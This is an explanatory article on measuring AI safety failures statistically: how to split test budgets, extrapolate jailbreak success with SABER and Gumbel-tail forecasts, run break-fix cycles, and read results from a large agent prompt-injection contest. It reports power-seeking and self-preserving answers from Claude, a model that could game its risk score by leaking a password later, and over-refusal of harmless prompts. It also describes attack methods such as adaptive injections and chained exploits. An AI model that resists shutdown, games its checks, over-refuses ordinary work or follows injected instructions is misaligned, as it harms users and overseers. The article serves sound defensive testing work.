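Samples this small are unreliable for finding rare failures. If a model answers a harmful request 1% of the time, ten attempts will usually all be refusals, and if one does produce an answer, a majority vote will still record a refusal. Even ten clean attempts leave an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harmful answers, which would do little to reassure a company about to deploy the model.

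*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* found that estimated failure rates for fixed prompts started near zero and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. Short tests give the right rate on average, but when failures are rare, most short tests show none and a few give a rate that is far too high. For example, if the true failure rate is 1%, one failure in ten attempts gives an estimate of 10%.

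### Dividing a fixed budget

Most tests cover many prompts, so the tester has to choose between adding prompts and making more attempts at each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. One arises because another selection of prompts would have been easier or harder, and the other because the same prompt can produce different outputs. With N prompts and K attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is:

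B/N + W/(N × K)

B is the variance of p between prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt at a given prompt. More attempts per prompt reduce only the W term.

Take the earlier example in which half of all prompts have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.1. Every prompt is 0.1 away from it, so B = 0.1² = 0.01. W is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. A tester with 1,000 attempts could divide them in these ways:

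| Division | Between-prompt part | Within-prompt part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 attempt each | 0.00001 | 0.00008 | 0.95 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 attempts each | 0.00010 | 0.00008 | 1.34 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 attempts each | 0.00100 | 0.00008 | 3.29 points |

The within-prompt part is the same in every row because the total number of attempts doesn't change. Using more prompts therefore gives a more precise average, as long as the prompts differ and adding new ones takes no extra resources. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors (2026)* derives the same result for a different measurement of language models.

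*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking (2026)* compared ways of dividing a real budget. Differences between test items accounted for about 80% of the variance. Repeating every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that first used every available item and then varied the prompt wording.

Good attack prompts cost money, however, especially if an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs as much as c attempts, making about √(c × W/B) attempts at each prompt gives the most precise average for a given budget. In the example, W/B is 8, so if writing a prompt costs as much as 50 attempts, the best number is √(50 × 8), or 20.

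If the tester has only 100 prompts, repeating them helps less and less. Going from one attempt per prompt to ten lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to 1.34. Going from ten to 100 takes another 9,000 attempts but lowers it only to 1.04, and no number of attempts on these prompts can bring it below 1.

Sometimes the tester cares only about the prompts in the test, for example when checking whether a fix has stopped a list of known attacks. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that only the variation between outputs for the same prompt matters then. Without the between-prompt variation, 100 prompts with ten attempts each give a standard error of 0.89 points. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formally separate accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical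 Models*. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises their work, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the population.

Sometimes the goal is to measure how success rates vary across prompts, which requires repeated attempts on at least some of them. One attempt at each of 1,000 prompts cannot show whether every prompt has a 10% success rate or half have 20% and the rest have 0%, and these possibilities have very different consequences for an attacker who keeps trying. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (2026)* collected 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts. At 100 responses per prompt, a clean result for one prompt gives an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate.

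### Attempts on the same prompt are not independent evidence

A tester who tries one prompt ten times learns about that prompt, but much less about any other. Miller warns that treating all the answers as independent gives the wrong standard error for the average. In the example, a tester who did this with 10 prompts and 100 attempts at each would report a standard error of 0.95 points instead of 3.29.

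Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same prompt, which equals B/(B + W), or 1/9 in the example. With ten attempts per prompt, the design effect is 2, so 1,000 attempts count as 500 independent ones. With 100 attempts per prompt, the design effect is 12, so the same 1,000 attempts count as about 83. Prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another can form groups in the same way, even if the tester sends each only once. In Kaur's calculation, groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce a benchmark's effective size to 29% of its nominal size.

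A clean result can mislead for the same reason. Suppose one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do. A tester who picks ten prompts at random has a 35% chance of picking none that work, in which case every attempt will fail. If the tester tries each prompt 100 times, the rule of three applied to all 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true average success rate is 10%. Only the ten prompts are independent observations, and they give an upper bound of 26%.

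Published results do not always make clear what the tester counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33–3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out how often a single response would be harmful, which is what a user would experience.

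### What the bounds assume

All these calculations assume that the system stays fixed, so a bound from one round does not carry over to the next. They also assume that the test prompts resemble those the system will receive in use. If a failure occurs only with a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but common in real traffic, even a very large clean test puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send.

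An adversary who searches for weak points breaks this assumption by changing prompts in the direction that seems to work instead of drawing them at random. Red teams can search in the same way, but they then have to count trials differently. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has completed one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial would mean starting again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information.

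The value of a clean result from such a campaign depends on how likely the campaign was to break a vulnerable system and how likely it was to break an acceptable one. In Kaur's made-up example, those chances are 90% and 10%, so a clean result is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a vulnerable one. That is about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts with no failures provide when the choice is between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system. Testers can estimate the chance of breaking a vulnerable system by running the campaign against a model they know to be vulnerable, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result.

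A bound for one attacker may also be a poor guide to another's success rate. For the coding scenarios that withstood 200 attempts from Gray Swan's original automated attacker, the upper bound on its success rate was 1.5% per attempt, if the attempts were independent. The retrained attacker broke most of those scenarios.

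## Can a small test predict failures at deployment scale?

A test with 100 attempts per request does not directly show how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, and a test with 1,000 queries is tiny next to the billions that popular models answer. Two methods use the pattern in a small test to estimate results at these larger scales. SABER predicts what happens when an attacker keeps retrying a fixed list of requests. The other method, from Anthropic, predicts how dangerous the worst of many untested queries will be.

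### More attempts at the same requests

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use SABER to estimate ASR@N from a smaller number of attempts, n, at each request. (Best-of-N sampling means making N attempts and needing only one to succeed.)

A simpler approach would be to estimate p for each request as its share of successful attempts, put each estimate into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and average the results. This average tends to be too low. A request with a p of 1% has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Its estimated p is then zero, and so is its predicted chance of success for any N, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

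SABER instead models how p varies across requests. It assumes that the values follow a Beta distribution, the family used above to describe a tester's beliefs. Here the distribution describes real differences between requests, and its density at p is proportional to:

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The parameters α and β set the shape of the distribution. A small α means many requests have a success probability close to zero. In Feng and colleagues' tests, α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44.

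The tester estimates α and β from the number of successes for each request. For any choice of the two, the probability of k successes in n attempts is:

(n choose k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying these probabilities across all requests gives the probability of the whole set of results, and a computer searches for the α and β that make it highest. Fitting to the counts allows for the uncertainty that comes from making only a few attempts per request. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an older way of fitting the distribution, which first sorts estimated success rates into bins, gave too much weight to very low rates.

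Errors at the low end matter because the low end determines what happens in a long series. After N attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mostly those with a p below about 1/N. In a Beta distribution, the share of requests below a small value x is roughly proportional to x^α, so the share that withstands N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over the whole distribution gives the full formula for large N:

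1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived the same law for repeated attempts at benchmark problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) showed that any distribution that follows a power law near p = 0 leads to this law, so the distribution does not have to be a Beta.

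The part in square brackets is the same for n and N, so dividing one equation by the other removes it. The result is what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose that 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. To predict the result for 1,000 attempts, the tester multiplies the remaining 40% by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398. This leaves 15.9%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 84%. If the confidence interval for α ran from 0.3 to 0.5, the prediction would range from 80% to 87%. With α at 0.4, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts per request.

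A larger α makes the success rate approach 100% faster. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite when they discuss attackers' budgets, but that statement contradicts their formula.) Since α differs between attacks, an attack that does worse on the first attempt can overtake another after more attempts.

### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests from HarmBench with every combination of three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request to predict ASR@1000. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

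| Attack | Target model | Measured ASR@1000 | Simple approach | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters | GPT-4.1 mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random changes to letters | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Generated suffixes (ADV-LLM) | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| Generated suffixes (ADV-LLM) | Llama 3.1 8B | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Rewritten prompts (Jailbreak-R1) | GPT-4.1 mini | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
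| Rewritten prompts (Jailbreak-R1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

SABER's average error across all 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. The paper's abstract also gives 1.66, but its introduction gives 1.25, which does not match the 12 errors it lists, and a later passage gives 1.8 for what appears to be the same setting. SABER is far more accurate than the simple approach by any of these figures.

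However, nine of the 12 predictions were too low, by as much as six points, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER underestimates more often than it overestimates. The main test also extrapolated only tenfold from the data. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 points to 2.9.

In a statistical check, the Beta distribution was compatible with the results in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other three had too many requests that succeeded almost always or almost never. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar problem with another attack. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, so a single Beta distribution could not represent both groups.

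A Beta distribution also gives every request a success probability p above zero, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, however good the safeguards are. In the example above, the formula predicts 99% after a million attempts per request. If a filter reliably blocked a fifth of the requests, the true rate could never exceed 80%.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension for such cases, which assumes that a share π of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate approaches 1 − π instead of 1. But 100 attempts per request provide little information about π, because they are usually too few to distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds very rarely. A tester who wants to predict a ceiling below 100% needs other evidence for it, such as knowledge of how the filter works.

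### The worst of many queries

Users of a deployed model keep sending new queries, and one of them may be far more effective at eliciting harmful behavior than any query in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how effective the worst queries will be.

They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled in response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the per-attempt success probability p under another name. It shows how close each query comes to causing a failure, even if a test has found none. For n deployment queries, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

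- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million probability of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behaviour frequency is zero, because no query reaches the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one of the million queries always elicits the behaviour and the rest never do, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 100%, while the behaviour frequency is one in a million.

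### Extending the tail

All three forecasts depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, which a small test mostly misses. Jones and colleagues estimate them with what they call the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Higher probabilities get higher scores, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.
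3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate S, the share of all queries that would score higher. In a test with 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

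The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, ln S falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this type, but it remains an assumption.

To find the score Q that one query in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

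ln(1/n) = aQ + b

Since ln(1/n) = −ln n, this gives:

Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Jones and colleagues print ln n − b, but the previous line of their derivation gives ln n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has the correct sign.

In a made-up test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The line through these two points has slope a = −3.32 and intercept b = −11.98.

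| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10^(−0.5), so each tenfold increase in rarity halves the exponent. A tester who saw almost no failures would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to cause a failure about a third of the time. With the misprinted sign, the forecast would be 99.9%.

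Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate the other two measures. For a threshold of 10%, it gives a behaviour frequency of 1 in 10,000. For the aggregate risk, they draw elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary queries and the line for rarer ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test misuse, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude trained without refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, typical as well as extreme.

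| Measure | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Errors are measured in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low. For worst-query risk, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7, so the forecasts outside that range were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

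Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would do so half the time. But even a forecast that exactly matched the probability exceeded by one query in n would underestimate the worst of n queries about 63% of the time, because the chance that all n stay below that level is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%.

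The Gumbel-tail method therefore tends to forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to how it ranks the evaluation queries. It treats the top query out of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 case, but on a logarithmic scale the top query is rarer than that on average, so the line climbs too quickly.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can compute it from the model's token probabilities without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other wordings, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The method's predictions of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the evaluation set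 but above 50% in the larger set, the method correctly predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.

The method also predicted failures that involved no attacker. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average prediction error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half that of the log-normal method. However, multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

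A red team can also use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was correct 79% of the time.

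### Measuring rare probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The judge was a small language model, and some of the responses it flagged may have been harmless. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless.

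Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusing, and sample from that version instead. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated p = average of [probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version] × h

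Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose that the original model gives harmful responses 0.01% of the time and the unsafe version 10% of the time, and that the ratio is the same for every harmful response, which makes it 0.001. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 0.01%. The original model would produce no harmful responses in 95% of 500-response tests.

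In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, and it can be unreliable if the unsafe version rarely produces the kinds of harmful response the original model would give.

Other methods need less access. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly shift effort towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the probability of single rare events, and suggests using these estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

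*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that produced the most extreme answers. The paper estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, which is easy to find for length but harder for a harmful request that a model either answers or refuses.

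### When the forecasts fail

SABER and the Gumbel-tail method both rely on the part of the data that a small test covers worst. SABER relies on the requests that are hardest to break, and most of these have produced no successful attacks. The Gumbel-tail method relies on the ten queries that come closest to failure, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast a lot. In tests of worst-query risk, increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

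Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on 85,601 real user prompts labeled for toxic content, from the public WildChat collection. They measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. For each of the eleven models, the typical forecast from 44 evaluation prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were least accurate, the true worst-query risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Jones and colleagues always used more than 44 evaluation prompts, so this was a harder test, but it shows that the method can underestimate risk.

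The direction of the error depends on the shape of the tail. If the highest scores level off, perhaps because they are close to a maximum, the straight-line forecast is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this with other measures, such as response length. If the scores rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.

The forecast can also be far too low when the evaluation set contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the queries. An evaluation set of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No extrapolation method can fix this if the common queries provide no information about the rare ones.

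Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its riskiest queries fall close to the forecast line, while discouraging changes that would make it riskier. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, the first version of the training left models unable to give usable replies, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

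Forecasts also fail when deployment queries differ from evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, and Feng and colleagues note that α and β describe a particular set of requests and may change if the requests do. When Schwarzer and Niekum evaluated the password game with only the mildest family of attack prompts and then deployed the model against the other families, the squared error more than quadrupled.

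Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A test with only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk that the request poses.

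Angell and colleagues measured 30% of these rewritten requests and accurately predicted the worst-query risk for the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, so both groups probably contained many versions of the same requests, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. Developers face a harder problem because users will also ask for things that nobody thought to include in the test. Eshra and colleagues, who generate their prompts artificially, describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures happen in deployment.

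Attackers can make the change deliberately, by learning from failed attempts or switching to a new technique. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and SABER assumes that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success. Extrapolating from the results of Gray Swan's first automated attacker, described above, might have predicted how often that attacker would succeed with more attempts, but not how much better its retrained successor would do.

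## What do further rounds find that repeated attempts do not?

Repeated attempts measure how often a known attack works on one version of a system. A new round can change the attacks, the system or both. If only the attacks change and the success rate rises, the earlier round missed something. If only the system changes, the results show whether the new version resists the same attacks better. If both change, testers can't tell which change caused a difference in the results unless they also run the old attacks on the new version or the new attacks on the old one.

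### Attacks written for a new model

CAISI also tried new attacks on the model from its 25-attempt hijacking test, described above. That model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, to write attacks specifically for the new version. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Matching that rate with the old attack would take about 14 independent attempts at each task, even if every task were equally vulnerable.

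The red teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, and CAISI measured the success rate on other, held-out tasks. Using separate tasks matters because a team that reports the best of many attacks partly selects for luck. Suppose a team writes 50 attacks, each with a 10% chance of success on any task, and tries each of them once on the same 20 tasks. There is an 89% chance that at least one attack will succeed on five or more tasks, an apparent success rate of at least 25%. On new tasks, that attack would succeed only about 10% of the time.

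Held-out tests also come closer to a real attacker's situation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests whether hidden instructions can make its Gemini models leak private data. DeepMind's attack programs refine each instruction on randomly chosen simulated conversations, then score it on conversations they have not used. A real attacker usually can't see the victim's conversation, so an instruction that works only on the conversations used to refine it poses little threat.

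CAISI's held-out tasks came from the same simulated office as the others, so CAISI tested whether the attacks would work elsewhere by trying them in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacks succeeded there too, which suggests that attackers may not need detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

Defences that look equally strong against fixed attacks can differ against attacks written for them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared AgentDojo's fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which revise the injected text after observing how the defended agent responds. Several defences had low attack success rates under the fixed attacks but rates of up to 50% under the adaptive ones.

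Testers in a further round can also combine weaknesses that seem harmless separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. It later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. More attempts to exploit the flaws alone would not have revealed this attack. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

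### One break-fix cycle

In their paper on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which red teaming and repairs alternate until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. They warn that a repair can introduce new risks, which is one reason to keep testing after it. One cycle can run as follows:

1. Freeze the version. The developer leaves the model, its standing instructions, its filters and its settings unchanged until the round ends, and keeps a copy for later comparisons.
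2. Replay old attacks. Testers run each one several times to allow for chance.
3. Search for new attacks, including some written for this particular version.
4. Classify the findings. Testers group the successes that exploit the same weakness, check how reliably they recur and rank them by the harm they could cause.
5. Fix the weaknesses. The developer may retrain the model, add a filter or restrict what the system can do.
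6. Retest the fixed version with the recorded attacks, fresh variants of them and ordinary requests.

Replaying old attacks takes little effort, but when they fail, the result can be hard to interpret. For the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's red team took strings of text that it had optimised to break an earlier model, Phi-3 medium, and tried them on Phi-4, where they did not work. Phi-4 may resist this kind of attack, or the strings may have been too specific to Phi-3 medium. Optimising new strings against Phi-4 would help to tell these explanations apart. *CART* (2026) describes a system that records past failures and searches for new forms of them as it retests. It found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, for every tested system where a comparison was available.

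How a developer classifies successful attacks affects how it fixes them, because a developer who sees ten successes as ten separate problems may block them one by one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government red teamers tested successive versions of the filters Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks. They found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerabilities instead of patching that one attack.

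Microsoft developed its Phi-3 models in break-fix cycles. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), one team trained the models and chose candidates for release, an independent red team attacked those candidates, and its findings guided the next round of training. After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts from the same red team, so the reduction for unfamiliar attacks may have been smaller.

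A model that refuses too much can score well on a retest that includes only attacks. Microsoft also used XSTest, a public benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3 medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3 small refused the most unsafe prompts of the three models, but it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe prompts than Phi-3 medium and far fewer harmless ones, so greater safety does not always require more unnecessary refusals.

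### A fix that blocks only the recorded prompts

Suppose a shop's chatbot must not give one customer's address to another. In the first round, testers find 20 prompts that make it do so, all claiming that the user is a courier. They send each prompt ten times, and 80 of the 200 attempts succeed. They also write 20 variants that make the same claim in different words, and withhold them from the developer.

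The developer adds a filter that recognises the 20 recorded prompts. The testers then repeat all their tests, along with 200 ordinary customer requests.

| Test | Original version | After the first fix | After the second fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded prompts: successes in 200 attempts | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants: successes in 200 attempts | 76 | 72 | 0 |
| Ordinary requests: refusals out of 200 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

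The first fix blocks every recorded prompt but has almost no effect on the variants. Sending the recorded prompts another 10,000 times would not reveal this weakness, because the filter would block them every time.

The second fix lets the chatbot look up an address only for a customer who is logged in to the account that holds it. This stops the recorded prompts and the variants, because the chatbot no longer has access to other customers' addresses. However, the chatbot now refuses 18 ordinary requests, mostly from people who ordered without an account. The developer may need another cycle to find a way to serve these customers safely.

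The testers also have to try the variants on the original version, because a variant that never worked would also fail after the fix and make the fix look effective. Once the developer has seen the variants, they are no longer a fair test of the next fix, so the testers have to write new ones.

Retraining can have the same weakness as the filter. Shi and colleagues warn that a model trained on attacks that worked against its predecessor may not resist unseen attacks, even in the same scenario, because hand-written examples cover too few of the possible attacks. Google DeepMind uses automated attackers to generate a wider range of attacks, and continuously tests past, current and future versions of Gemini.

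### A competition with 464 attackers

A public competition can bring in many more attackers than a company's own red team. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues worked with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers to analyse a three-week contest hosted by Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In the contest's 41 scenarios, the agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its graphical interface. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

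In all, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Participants broke every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action to trigger, and chose which models and scenarios to attack.

The contest's targets changed between waves. The opening wave had four scenarios, which the final results leave out, and the two main waves had another 37 in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became a target at the start of the last wave. Throughout the contest, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Gray Swan concluded that there was "no sign of a plateau".

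However, participants can keep succeeding at a steady rate without finding new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who reworded a successful attack could score again. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against several models also became more frequent after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. New scenarios would have given them more chances to reuse it.

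After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The set included 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. Between 44% and 81% of these succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, a much more vulnerable model, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this one-way pattern. The pattern gives red teams a reason to collect attacks from the most robust models they can break, because attacks collected only from weaker models make an easy test.

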